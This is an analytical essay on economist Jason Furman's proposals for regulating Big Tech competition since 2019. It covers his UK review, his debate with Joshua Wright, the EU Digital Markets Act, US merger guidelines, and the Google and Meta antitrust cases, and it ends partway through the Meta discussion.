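# Jason Furman on competition policy for Big Tech and AI since 2019

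## The 2019 framework: why digital markets tip and what Furman proposed

Competition policy is the body of law governments use to try to stop companies from shutting out rivals. Authorities mostly enforce it case by case, by suing a company that has abused a dominant position or blocking a merger that would create one. By the late 2010s, several governments doubted that this approach was enough for companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon, and commissioned reviews.

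Jason Furman led the British review. An economist at the Harvard Kennedy School, he had chaired the Council of Economic Advisers in Barack Obama's second term. The Chancellor of the Exchequer appointed his five-member Digital Competition Expert Panel of economists, lawyers and computer scientists in 2018, and it published *Unlocking digital competition* in March 2019. Furman has since applied the same ideas to the European Union's Digital Markets Act, American antitrust suits and the market for AI models.

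The panel concluded that competition in digital markets was too weak and that the right rules could strengthen it. Some of the people it heard from thought instead that digital platforms were natural monopolies, like electricity networks, and needed the same kind of regulation. Others thought competition was already adequate. The panel kept the consumer welfare standard, the principle that authorities should judge a competition case by its effect on consumers. A technology-industry blog post, the Disruptive Competition Project's *Furman Report on Digital Competition Urges Adoption of Pro-Competition Policies*, described that choice and the panel's reluctance to break companies up as the notable features of its approach.

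Furman presented the argument to the antitrust subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 18 October 2019. The written version of his testimony, published in *Competitive Edge*, a blog series of the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, is the most compact statement of the framework. He called the panel's main proposal, a new regulator for digital markets, "fully applicable in the United States", but said only that many of the other recommendations applied there.

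### Why digital markets tip

A market tips when one or two companies come to dominate it. Furman told the subcommittee that this had already happened in online search, mobile operating systems, digital advertising and social media. Each had two dominant companies, mostly from the same five: Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. The Digital Competition Expert Panel collected British figures that suggest similar concentration. In December 2018 Google accounted for over 92% of the page views that British users reached through a search engine, and forecasters expected Google and Facebook together to take 54% of digital advertising revenue in 2017. These figures are rough indicators because the panel did not have time to define each market's boundaries.

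Furman attributed the pattern to a handful of economic features that occur together.

Economies of scale come first in his list. A search engine costs a great deal to build but almost nothing to offer to one more user, so the average cost keeps falling as the company grows. Car factories have economies of scale too, but unlike websites, they face transport costs that limit how far they can profitably ship. Economies of scope are savings from running several services at once. A company with a search engine can start a map service using the same engineers, brand and much of the same user data.

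Network effects make a service more useful to each user as more people join it. The effect is direct in a telephone or social network, where users want to reach each other. It can also run between two groups, as when buyers go to the marketplace with the most sellers and sellers go where the buyers are. For example, developers who were already writing apps for Apple's and Google's mobile systems saw little reason to write them again for Microsoft's, which had few users. According to press accounts, this helps explain why Microsoft gave up on smartphones in 2017.

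Consumers' behavioural biases matter because people tend to stay with whatever a device offers them first. Google reportedly paid Apple $1 billion in 2014 to remain the default search engine on the iPhone, although changing the setting takes little effort. In spoken answers printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Online Platforms and Market Power, Part 3* (2020), Furman said Google would not pay so much for the default if consumers switched easily.

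Incumbents also hold data that newcomers lack. The Digital Competition Expert Panel described two feedback loops. In one, a company learns from its users' behaviour and improves the service, which attracts more users. In the other, it uses data to sell better-targeted advertising and spends the revenue on improving the service. Furman's example at the hearing was a bright kid in a garage who writes a good search algorithm but has nothing like Google's record of how people search, and so cannot make it work nearly as well.

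The role of data is probably the most contested item on the list. Roslyn Layton of the American Enterprise Institute, a fellow witness who had worked in the analytics industry, told the House Judiciary Committee that data lose value with age and that innovators look for opportunities elsewhere. The panel called the evidence mixed but concluded that data were a material barrier to entry. More data seem to help most with rare search queries, while an analysis of Netflix suggested that the returns to extra data can diminish quickly.

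Raising capital is harder for a digital start-up than for, say, a haulage firm, which can borrow against its lorries. Software and a half-built user base are poor collateral, and a start-up can lose money for years. Amazon made losses or thin profits until 2016.

The panel gave brands the least explanation. It noted that online consumers are loyal to names they know, and cited a survey in which 59% of Britons aged 16 to 36 said they "always" or "often" began their online shopping on Amazon. Those answers could reflect loyalty to the brand, but they could equally reflect habit or Amazon's prices and delivery times.

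Each of these features also occurs outside the internet, but Furman claims that their combination is unique to digital markets. Scott Morton (2019), a Yale economist who had chaired a parallel inquiry at the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, gave the same subcommittee a similar list in *Online Platforms and Market Power Part 2*. Furman commended the inquiry's recommendations to Congress. The two separate reviews reached much the same diagnosis, but neither list assigns weights to the features, which makes it hard to predict which markets will tip.

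Some digital markets do not tip. The Digital Competition Expert Panel found five strong competitors in price comparison for financial services, and a range of coexisting dating sites. Dating has strong network effects, which alone would be expected to produce a single winner. The panel's explanation is multihoming, the use of several competing services at once. People put profiles on more than one site, so a small site can attract users without persuading them to leave a large one. This matters for Furman's later proposals because, if concentration depends partly on how hard it is to switch or multihome, and companies' technical choices help determine that, a regulator can try to reduce concentration by changing those choices.

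### Replacing the leader

Economists distinguish competition in the market, which is rivalry among companies selling at the same time, from competition for the market, which is the chance that a newcomer replaces the leader. A market with one dominant company may still be competitive in the second sense, because a monopolist that fears replacement has to keep improving. The large platforms made this argument in their defense, and Furman conceded that it was harder to give a definitive answer about competition for the market.

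There is some historical support for the platforms' argument. IBM dominated computer hardware in the 1960s and early 1970s, until personal computers and software made hardware less important. Microsoft's hold on operating systems and browsers then mattered less as activity moved to the internet. Google displaced Yahoo, and Facebook displaced MySpace.

The first of Furman's two replies was that governments had brought antitrust cases against both IBM and Microsoft, and that the changes might never have happened without them. If so, the examples support intervention. But he offered this only as a possibility and did not try to separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of the new technology.

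His other reply was that Google and Facebook won in the early days of the web, when leaders were smaller and did not last. The Digital Competition Expert Panel noted that AltaVista led online search for two years and Lycos for one, whereas Google had led for more than a decade. It also compared MySpace's peak of around 100 million monthly visitors with Facebook's more than two billion monthly users. The panel had reason to expect the difference to persist. Search engines reportedly began to use machine learning only in 2003, so the early leaders could not use a large stock of user data to improve their product.

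A decade of dominance does not by itself show that a company is safe, since IBM dominated for more than a decade before it lost its position. Furman's case in 2019 therefore rested on the barriers to entry and on his expectation, which he later gave up, that AI would favour the companies already holding the most data.

### What a free product can cost

Most of these services are free to use, so it is less obvious that a lack of competition harms anyone. Furman described four ways it can still harm consumers.

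The competitive price of a free digital service might be below zero, in which case users are being overcharged. They supply data that advertisers value, and if several search engines had to bid for those data, some might pay people to search. The Digital Competition Expert Panel supported the idea with research in which people valued email almost 30 times as highly as social media, although both are free and social media may collect more data. This is weak evidence, since people can value two free things very differently without being overcharged for either.

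Advertising costs reach consumers in a more familiar way, through the prices of the goods advertised. If two companies control most online advertising and can charge more for it, a shoe shop that advertises with them passes some of the extra cost on to everyone who buys its shoes, including people who never click on an advertisement.

A platform that cannot raise its price can still lower its quality by collecting more personal data or showing more advertisements, and users who dislike this have few alternatives. Furman's example was a consumer who can delete Facebook but then has no other service on which to find her friends.

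The last harm is lost innovation. A dominant platform has less reason to innovate, and the companies around it have more reason to build small improvements it can absorb than products that might replace it. The panel found this harm the most worrying. It is also the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe products that were never made.

The panel also considered the benefits of digital markets, citing research in which a typical American adult valued free digital services at several thousand dollars a year. It accepted that scale produces part of that value and that a concentrated market may sometimes be the efficient outcome. Furman therefore wanted a remedy that would keep the benefits of scale while letting rivals enter.

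### The proposed regulator

That remedy was ex ante regulation, meaning rules of conduct that apply before anyone has proved harm. Furman thought lawsuits were necessary but too slow. By the time a case ends, the rival may be out of business and the platform may have moved on, and other companies learn little about what they may do from a ruling on one narrow practice. He also wanted stricter merger control, but that could not undo past acquisitions. The panel therefore proposed a "digital markets unit", and by October 2019 Furman was advising the British government, unpaid, on how to set it up. For the United States, he had no strong view on whether to create a new agency or give the job to the Federal Trade Commission, so long as somebody carried out three functions.

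#### A code of conduct

An enforceable code would apply only to companies with strategic market status, the British label for a company that others must go through to reach a market. Both market share and the company's position as a "gateway" or "bottleneck" would count towards the designation. Apple's and Google's app stores fit the description, because developers have almost no other way to reach phone owners. The Digital Competition Expert Panel wanted the status to apply only to companies whose market power was large and lasting, and the regulator would review each designation every three to five years.

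The regulator would write the code together with the platforms, the businesses that depend on them and other interested parties. Furman and the panel suggested three principles for it:

- Business users get access to the platform on fair, consistent and transparent terms.
- The same standard governs rankings, reviews and prominence.
- The platform may not unfairly restrict or penalise businesses for using other routes to customers.

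The panel worked through an example, modelled on a real case, in which a search engine places its own price-comparison service at the top of its results and pushes rival services down. This is self-preferencing, in which a platform favours its own products over those of businesses that depend on it. The European Commission had fined Google €2.4 billion for such conduct in 2017, and Google's appeal was still under way in 2019. Under the code, the search engine would know beforehand that undue preference for its own services broke the rules. If it went ahead anyway, the regulator could demand information on a short deadline and issue a binding order, aiming to settle the matter in weeks or months, while the rival services were still in business. That speed depends on the parties agreeing in advance on what counts as "undue".

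#### Open standards and data mobility

The second function addresses network effects directly. Data mobility is a user's ability to move personal data, such as a music library or a purchase history, from one service to another. Open standards go further. They are shared technical specifications that let rival services work with one another, which is called interoperability. Furman gave the House Judiciary Committee the example of email. If a single company had invented it, that company's customers might have been able to write only to one another, and email would have looked like a natural monopoly. Because the standards are open, people can email a friend without knowing which provider the friend uses.

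On social media, this would let someone post from one network and reach friends on another, so a new network could be useful before everybody's friends had joined. The Digital Competition Expert Panel saw difficulties, such as deciding who is responsible when a friend's badly secured app misuses someone's posts. Furman told Congress that the step was not "self-executing" and that regulators would have to work through it use by use. Companies were already cooperating on some transfers, but a dominant company has limited interest in making it easy for users to leave.

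The panel cited Open Banking as evidence that requiring companies to share data can work. The British competition authority had required the largest banks to share account information with other providers, in a standard format, when a customer asked. By early 2019, around 200 organisations were seeking authorisation to offer services built on it. This showed that new companies wanted to enter the market, but it was too early to tell whether customers would move in large numbers. Bank accounts also have much weaker network effects than Facebook.

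#### Access to data

In some markets, a new company needs more data than its own customers bring with them. A rival search engine, for instance, would need to know what millions of other people search for and which results they choose. The regulator could therefore require a company to open some of its data to competitors, with personal details removed or aggregated.

The Digital Competition Expert Panel pointed to Transport for London, which publishes live travel data for anyone to use. The app Citymapper uses the data to compete with the agency's own journey planner, and the consultancy Deloitte estimated the yearly benefits and savings from the open data at up to £130 million. But Transport for London is a public body that chose to publish, and forcing a private company to share its data could weaken its reason to collect it. The panel treated mandatory sharing as the most intrusive of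 the three tools, for use only where milder ones would fail. It preferred sharing raw data to sharing a company's own analysis of it, possibly in a controlled environment that only approved businesses could enter.

#### Who would be exempt

Small companies and new entrants would not have to follow the code. At the House Judiciary Committee hearing, Kelly Armstrong, a Republican from North Dakota, worried that new rules would hurt small technology firms as post-crisis banking regulation had hurt community banks, which cannot afford large compliance staffs. Furman agreed that regulation often entrenches large companies, but said competition rules can avoid this because the conduct they cover does harm only when a company has bottleneck power. A small marketplace that favours its own products or turns sellers away does little damage, since the sellers can go elsewhere. The exemption is less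 complete for data mobility, where the panel thought that a second tier of companies, below those with strategic market status, might also have to take part.

### Where competition does not help

Furman said explicitly that competition has limits, because it gives people more of what they want. Many consumers want privacy, so rival platforms would have a reason to offer it. That may not be enough if people think too little about what they give away, or if privacy is a human right that should not depend on demand, which is the view behind the EU's data protection law. He left open whether the United States also needed general privacy rules. More competition, by itself, would increase the supply of harmful content, because some consumers want child pornography or instructions for building weapons of mass destruction.

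## Rules set in advance: Furman's defence of regulation and his doubts about the EU Digital Markets Act

On 21 October 2020, the day after the US government sued Google over its search business, Furman defended his proposed regulator in a half-hour debate with Joshua Wright, a law professor who had sat on the Federal Trade Commission from 2013 to 2015. The motion was that digital platforms need a new regulatory regime. The transcript, the Technology Policy Institute's *Jason Furman and Joshua Wright Debate*, shows that both men wanted to stop anticompetitive conduct without losing the benefits these companies bring consumers, but disagreed about whether the courts already do this well enough.

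### The debate with Joshua Wright

Furman's first premise was that digital markets have many characteristics of a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. He therefore thought the question was no longer whether to regulate them but how. Some people had put a similar view to his panel in 2019, comparing digital markets with electricity networks. But Furman added that a utility's monopoly comes from the cost of running a pipe to every house, while a platform's comes partly from technical choices that a regulator can get it to change, such as whether its service works with others.

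He then considered the alternatives. Breaking up the companies would remove the need for a regulator, since the pieces would compete with each other, but he was nervous about disrupting the market. (His account of tipping suggests that one of the pieces might also come to dominate again, though he did not raise this problem.) Lawsuits would be too slow and unpredictable, as he had argued in 2019. He also did not want to wait for a new technology to displace the leaders, since he still expected AI to favour them. He therefore favoured a "light-touch" regulator with the functions his panel had proposed.

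Most of this argument depends on the claim that courts do badly, and Wright focused on that claim. In an antitrust case the plaintiff must show that the conduct harmed competition. Wright thought this was a strength, because the same conduct can help consumers in one case and hurt them in another. When the Federal Trade Commission investigated Google for favouring its own services, its economists tested the theories of harm against data, a step that a flat ban would skip, and the commissioners found no violation.

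Furman replied that some harms are much harder to prove than others. Economists can estimate how a merger between two chains of filling stations would affect petrol prices, but assessing lost innovation and lower quality takes more judgement. When the evidence was uncertain, Furman would have given the platforms less benefit of the doubt. He also said that the system had always erred towards leniency. His evidence came mostly from mergers, so it did little to show that courts had been too lenient about conduct.

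Wright next objected that regulators escape serious review by judges. Furman pointed out that American agencies have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act and that people sue them constantly. If anything, he said, they tend to be captured and serve the companies they regulate. On the first point, Wright replied persuasively that a court reviewing a fixed rule considers whether the rule makes sense, but never whether a particular company's conduct hurt anyone. Furman's remark about capture also counts against his own proposal, since a digital regulator would face the same pressure.

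Wright and Furman mostly exchanged impressions of the history of regulation. Wright cited abuses in telecoms, railways and electricity. Furman agreed that some of those rules had made very little sense, but said almost none had been a calamity.

Wright had also noticed that the people who asked for clear rules asked only for clear prohibitions. If uncertainty were the problem, he argued, they would also want safe harbours, which are types of conduct that the law declares legal in advance. Furman said the biggest safe harbour in his plan was its exemption for smaller companies. This protects newcomers, but it does not specify what Google may safely do, even though unpredictability for companies was one of Furman's main complaints about the courts.

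Audience support for a new regime fell from 60% before the debate to 27% afterwards. The transcript does not give the number of voters or show that the same people voted both times, and the question was broad. Wright had talked at length about harsher proposals, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's, that would stop platforms from selling their own products on their own sites. Furman also opposed those proposals, and argued that defining a sensible regime was the best way to prevent them. Some listeners may have been voting against the harsher proposals rather than the regime Furman supported.

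### How the Digital Markets Act works

The European Commission proposed its own version, the Digital Markets Act, two months later. The Act entered into force in November 2022, and the first companies had to comply by March 2024.

The law applies to "gatekeepers", which the Commission identifies mainly by size. According to *Guarding the Gates*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, a company qualifies if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual European turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and offers the same service in at least three member states. The service must also have 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and the company must meet these thresholds for three years. By April 2026 the Commission had designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft for a total of 23 services, according to its *Review of Regulation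 (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

From six months after designation, a gatekeeper has to follow a list of obligations. Among other things, it must:

- let other companies' services work with its own in certain situations;
- give businesses the data they generate on its platform;
- let those businesses promote offers and sign up customers elsewhere;
- rank its own products by the same standard as everyone else's;
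- let users remove pre-installed apps;
- get consent before tracking people outside the service to target advertising.

Stan (2026) reported in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* that fines can reach 10% of global sales, or 20% for repeat breaches.

The panel's British model differs from the EU's mainly in who writes the rules and when. European legislators put one list into the statute for every gatekeeper. In Britain, a regulator designates a company and then writes requirements for that company. Lambert (2022), in *Addressing Big Tech's Market Power*, argued that the two approaches have different weaknesses. Fixed rules cause harmful errors because legislators need to know a great deal about each business to get them right. A regulator with continuing discretion can adapt, but it attracts lobbying from the companies it oversees and from rivals who want an advantage.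 Lambert, a law professor at the University of Missouri, concluded that antitrust's slowness was the smaller problem. Furman accepted the risk of lobbying in order to get rules that fit each company.

The size thresholds also do not reflect his view of which companies are most concerning. In January 2020, he told the economist Tyler Cowen on the podcast Conversations with Tyler (*Jason Furman on Productivity, Competition, and Growth (Ep. 103)*) that Amazon was probably lowest on his list of concerns, since its shop competed with physical retailers and it had grown largely by being efficient. Search and social media worried him most, partly for social and democratic reasons that he thought probably mattered more than competition.

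### Furman's verdict in March 2022

When negotiators agreed on the Digital Markets Act, Furman discussed it in a radio interview, Marketplace's *Europe takes aim at Big Tech’s “gatekeepers”*. He said it was similar to what he had recommended but went "a little bit further in ways that I worry could end up hurting consumers". He thought the Europeans were right to try to prevent problems in advance, because "just suing the companies in court doesn't work". But he worried that some of the rules could limit bundling that benefits people, such as Google products that work together, or an iPhone that runs well because no app can interfere with it.

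He still thought the general approach should serve as a roadmap for the United States. He added that Europe is so large that companies might find it easier to follow its standard everywhere than to run several systems. That has happened only in part. Japan and Britain have passed laws with similar aims, but Apple has chosen to run two systems for at least some features, releasing them later in the EU than elsewhere and blaming the Digital Markets Act for the delay.

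### Working through Apple's app store

The interviewer pointed out that the law might loosen Apple's hold on its very profitable app store. Furman said public policy should not aim to protect those profits. In his view, companies like Apple make money partly by inventing things people like, which is good, and partly by extending their power from one area to another and making it hard to leave, which is bad. He wanted a law that preserved the first and constrained the second.

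Furman did not go through Apple's rules one by one, but his test is easy to apply to some of them. Apple checks apps for malware before it lists them. That makes the phone safer without making it harder to leave, so it would pass his test as long as Apple holds its own apps to the same standard. Apple has also restricted developers from telling customers that a subscription costs less on the developer's website. This restriction does not make the phone work better, and it keeps payments inside Apple's store. It would fail Furman's test, and the Digital Markets Act forbids it. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for it, and Apple appealed.

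The ban on rival app stores is harder to judge, because it gives Apple a way to keep harmful apps out but also leaves developers with no other way to sell an iPhone app. The Digital Markets Act requires Apple to allow other stores. Furman may have had this rule in mind when he commented on apps interfering with the iPhone, though he did not say so. Applying his test would require finding out how much more fraud people suffer when they use outside stores, and whether a security check would prevent most of it.

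Furman had sounded less worried about such drawbacks in 2020. Cowen argued that compulsory data portability could lock in current practices, because a new virtual-reality network might hold data that Facebook could not use. Furman said he would impose the requirement only on large companies. Cowen replied that everyone else would still have to build around those companies' standard. Furman agreed that this was worrying but did not see it as a reason to give up. He doubted that compulsory interoperability would have stopped Apple from inventing Animoji, its animated emoji, and said the world would have managed without them.

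Furman's test is in tension with his case for clear rules. It depends on what each restriction does to consumers, so somebody has to weigh evidence about each one, as Wright wanted judges to do. The European list avoids most of that work, but as a result it will sometimes ban a restriction that helps people. In the British model, the regulator weighs the evidence before it writes the rule, which is probably the closest of the three approaches to what Furman wanted.

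### Has the European law been faster and clearer?

Google's search results allow a reasonable comparison of EU antitrust law and the Digital Markets Act, because the Commission has pursued the same kind of conduct under both. Its antitrust case over Google's shopping service took more than six years to reach a fine in 2017, and Google's appeals lasted until 2024. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission opened an investigation in March 2024 and reached a decision in July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) announced €460 million for favouring Google's own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results, and €430 million for restricting what app developers could tell customers. The investigation took 28 months, which is much faster than the antitrust case but much slower than the weeks or months that Furman's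 panel had hoped for, and Google can still appeal.

The rules have turned out less clear than the list suggests. Developers are supposed to be able to direct customers to other offers without paying a fee, but the Commission accepted that Google may charge one for first bringing a developer a customer. Google and the Commission still had to argue about the amount, and the Commission found that Google's fees were too high and ran for too long.

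The Commission's review in April 2026 judged the law "fit for purpose". It reported that more than 40 companies had built data-portability tools into their services, and that new messaging providers could connect with WhatsApp. Furman hoped for this kind of market entry, though the review's examples do not show how many people have switched. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Commission's Seven Claims, Tested* objected that the Commission was assessing its own work with evidence it had picked, and had not said what would have happened without the law. The objection seems fair. CSIS also saw little evidence of a measurable benefit to European innovation.

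American officials have a different complaint. Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026) quoted a White House spokesman who listed fines alongside "other forms of extortion" against American technology companies. Furman told Cowen in 2020 that European antitrust was fair, citing the Commission's decision to block a merger between Germany's Siemens and France's Alstom despite both governments' anger. But he thought politicians had designed digital taxes partly to hit American companies. The Digital Markets Act falls somewhere between antitrust and digital taxes. Officials enforce it, but politicians chose the thresholds, and five of the seven gatekeepers are American.

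### Cloud computing and AI

Kirkwood (2026) reported in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* that many respondents to the Commission's review wanted new obligations for AI and cloud computing. The Commission decided to concentrate on enforcing the existing ones. According to *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*, a note by the law firm Perkins Coie, the Commission will apply them to AI that a gatekeeper builds into a designated service, and possibly to chatbots that count as virtual assistants, a category already in the law. Google, for example, has proposed ways of applying the July decision to the AI-written answers in its search results.

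In June 2026 the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) set out why Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should become gatekeeper services even though neither meets the size thresholds. The Commission reasoned that customers find it costly to leave, that the two companies have invested far more than their competitors, and that they seem to keep much of the new demand for AI computing inside their own systems. This reasoning is closer to Furman's idea of a bottleneck than the usual test of user numbers is. Amazon replied that another EU law, the Data Act, already covers cloud services and that more rules could deter investment. Stan reported that the Commission had planned to decide in November. Pritchard (2026) reported in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* that it had not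 named either service by 6 December.

### Britain and the United States

Britain took five years to give Furman's digital markets unit its legal powers, in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority, which houses the unit, gave strategic market status to Google for search and to Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. The search designation covered the AI-written answers on Google's results page but not its separate chatbot, Gemini. Each designation lasts five years but does not itself prohibit anything, because the authority must still write and consult on each requirement. These first designations included search, one of the two markets that worried Furman most in 2020, but no social network.

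The United States has no equivalent law. The nearest proposal is the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which a Senate committee approved with votes from both parties in early 2022. The full Senate never voted on it, and supporters reintroduced it in June 2026. The Daily Economy's opinion piece *The EU's Digital Markets Act Failed. Why Are US Politicians Copying It?* argues that the bill would import Europe's mistakes. The 2022 version was more cautious than the European law in one respect, since the government would have had to show material harm to competition to stop a large platform from favouring its own products. That would have met part of Wright's objection about the burden of proof. But the bill relied on the existing agencies and the courts, so it would have kept some of the delay that led Furman to propose a regulator. When Furman endorsed the European approach as a roadmap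 in 2022, he did not mention any particular American bill.

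## US lawsuits and mergers: what Furman expects from the courts

The United States has no digital regulator, so judges decide whether a large technology company may buy another and whether it has abused its position. Furman wanted stricter control of acquisitions, but he doubted that lawsuits could replace a regulator.

### Two ways to get a merger wrong

Competition authorities generally worry less about companies that grow on their own, presumably by being efficient, than about companies that grow by buying others. A merger can also be efficient, but it may remove a rival. Because officials have to predict a merger's effects, they may block a harmless one or allow a harmful one. Stricter enforcement stops more harmful mergers, but also more harmless ones.

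Furman told Congress in 2019 that merger enforcement was too weak. Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft had made more than 400 acquisitions in the previous decade, and the authorities had allowed them all. They had therefore blocked no harmless ones, but Furman thought they had probably allowed some harmful ones. In the Technology Policy Institute debate a year later, he pointed out that one company now owned three of the largest social networks because of mergers. Google had also bought YouTube, the advertising firm DoubleClick and the navigation app Waze.

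Wright replied that Furman had cited no evidence of systematic mistakes because there was none. He said the law already presumed a merger was illegal if it produced a market share above 30%, and he believed companies had defeated only three government merger challenges in a decade. Furman admitted he did not know how many harmful mergers had gone through, but thought the number was "probably somewhat larger than zero".

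Wright was right that the 400 acquisitions are weaker evidence than they seem. If all of them were harmless, a perfect authority would also have blocked none. Many were small, and Furman expected the vast majority to be allowed even under the stricter law he wanted. His case therefore depends on a few large or strategically important purchases, and it is hard to know how those companies would have developed on their own.

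But Wright's evidence was not much better. The government's success in court reflects only the mergers it chose to challenge, and it had challenged none of these. The 30% presumption also works poorly for purchases of start-ups. Instagram was small when Facebook bought it in 2012, so its market share was a poor guide to whether it would become a serious rival. I think Furman's inference justifies closer scrutiny of such purchases, but it does not show how much competition the country has lost.

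Furman proposed that the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department hire more people who understand computer science. When reviewing a merger, the agencies would look beyond short-run prices to future innovation, including whether the target might become a competitor and whether the buyer's data would keep others out. Courts had made mergers increasingly hard to block, so he also proposed that Congress clarify the legal standards and shift some of the burden of proof to the merging companies.

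The burden of proof matters most when the company being bought is young. Neither the government nor Facebook may be able to prove whether a two-year-old start-up would have become a challenger, so whoever has the burden will often lose. A 2021 House bill would have required the largest platforms to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that a company they wanted to buy was not a potential competitor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025). Such a rule could discourage people from founding companies they hope to sell, but Furman thought innovation would be better if more founders wanted to be the next Google instead of being bought by Google.

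### The argument over the 2023 merger guidelines

In July 2023 the Biden administration published draft merger guidelines, which describe how the federal antitrust agencies assess mergers. Furman responded in the Wall Street Journal with Carl Shapiro, a Berkeley economist who had worked on antitrust at the Justice Department. In their opening, which the Harvard Kennedy School (2023) reprinted, they praised President Biden's emphasis on merger enforcement but said his officials had "compiled a weak record in federal court". They wanted guidelines that would help the government win in court.

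Furman and Shapiro (2023), in *How Biden Can Get Antitrust Right*, argued that the draft would not do this. Earlier guidelines had set out widely accepted economics, and for at least 25 years even companies fighting the government in court had accepted that framework. The draft relied more on the regulators' own reading of case law, especially *Brown Shoe*, a much-criticised 1962 Supreme Court decision.

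Furman and Shapiro also objected to what the draft would prohibit. Under the draft, mergers should not "entrench or extend a dominant position", and a 30% market share counted as dominant. They feared that if a retailer of that size bought a delivery company, cut its costs and won more customers, the merger would be illegal because it had made the retailer more efficient. Efficiencies also would not count in favour of a merger that furthered a trend towards concentration, even if consumers and workers gained. They asked readers to imagine applying that rule to the car industry in the 1910s.

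The regulators said they wrote new guidelines because the old ones no longer fitted the modern economy, so it is odd that they relied on *Brown Shoe*, a case from 1962. A better defence of citing it is that judges have to follow Supreme Court precedent whatever economists think of it. In the 2025 Meta case, the judge still used factors from *Brown Shoe* to decide which companies competed with each other. That supports citing the case, but it doesn't support a presumption against growth.

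People who oppose corporate size itself would answer that a very large company can have too much political influence even if it is efficient and its prices are low. Furman shared some of the social and democratic worries about search and social media, but wanted to address them with other policies.

Furman's position on mergers is stricter than that of Wright, who thought existing law was adequate, but it still lets a large company grow by merger if the public benefits. This is consistent with what Furman told Congress in 2019, when he wanted legislators to shift some of the burden of proof but still let companies defend a merger by showing its benefits. The agencies' final guidelines, issued in December 2023, dropped the 30% definition of dominance but kept the rule against entrenching a dominant position.

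### Furman's forecast for the Facebook case

In December 2020 the Federal Trade Commission and 40 states sued Facebook, now Meta, arguing that it had illegally kept a monopoly in social networking by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. The commission had reviewed both purchases at the time and allowed them.

Furman told the Harvard Kennedy School the following week that he thought the case was worth bringing, but he worried that it would "take a long time and may not succeed". Even a case this sweeping would leave out many companies and practices, so he expected regulation would still be necessary. He wanted data-mobility rules, which he compared to the telecoms regulator's decision to let people keep their phone numbers when they changed provider.

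### Google: a victory with a limited remedy

The Justice Department's case against Google, filed two months earlier, went better. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. Google had paid Apple, phone makers and others to make it the default search engine, and people entered about half of all American searches in places covered by these agreements. In 2021 Google paid its partners more than $26 billion.

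The findings support Furman's 2019 conclusions that defaults matter and that data are a barrier to entry. An analysis of 3.7 million distinct phrases that people typed into Google, Microsoft's Bing or both over one week found that 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. Bing therefore had far fewer chances to learn how to answer unusual questions.

The remedies were milder than the government wanted. Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, barred exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, Chrome browser, voice assistant and AI chatbot, Gemini. Google must also give approved competitors some data on how people use its search engine and a single snapshot of part of its index of web pages. It must supply them with search results and advertisements while they build their own technology. But it can keep Chrome and Android, and it can continue paying to be the default. Winston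 & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025) dates the final judgment, which runs for six years, to 5 December 2025.

Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome because a break-up requires strong evidence that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly. Google's contracts had contributed significantly, but so had the quality of its search engine. Chrome also depends on Google's infrastructure, and he feared that the browser would get worse under a new owner.

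He allowed the payments for a different reason. If he banned them, Apple and others would probably keep Google as the default for the sake of their customers, and Google would save billions. Browser makers and phone companies would lose income, which could make phones more expensive and mean fewer new features.

AI affected the remedy in two ways. No witness at the original trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Mehta included Gemini in the restrictions so that Google could not use its dominance in search to take over the new market. But he also had "hope" that AI companies could compete with Google for default placement because of the money flowing into them, which made him more willing to let the payments continue.

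The evidence for that hope was mixed. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google's AI-written answers had increased its US searches by 1.5% to 2%, and no existing rival had taken market share from it. Mehta said he might reconsider a ban on payments if competition did not recover.

Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, approved of most of the decision, including the refusal to break Google up. Brookings' *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* reached a conclusion closer to Furman's. It warned that Google could gain from arguing about which data it had to share, and called for policy to move beyond litigation. A roughly similar dispute has since arisen, with Google complaining that the government is demanding more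 than the court intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

The case also shows why Furman thought lawsuits were too narrow. Mehta had to fit the remedy to the conduct he had found illegal, so he refused to prohibit Google from favouring its own products, which Furman's code of conduct would have covered. The order to share data resembles the third function of Furman's proposed regulator, but a regulator could require updated copies of the index as the web changes.

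### Meta: why the government lost

Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* in November 2025. He explained that the commission can seek an injunction only against a present or imminent violation. It therefore had to prove that Meta was currently a monopoly, regardless of whether it had been one when it bought Instagram.

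The commission said Meta competed only with apps for keeping up with friends, mainly Snapchat. But Americans spent just 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at friends' content. They spent most of the rest watching videos from strangers, much like those on TikTok. During a Facebook and Instagram outage in October 2021, use of TikTok and YouTube rose more than use of Snapchat. If the market includes TikTok and YouTube, Meta had about 30% of the time people spent. Even with YouTube excluded, the commission's own expert put Meta's share at 54%, below the 60% minimum that courts usually require for a monopoly.

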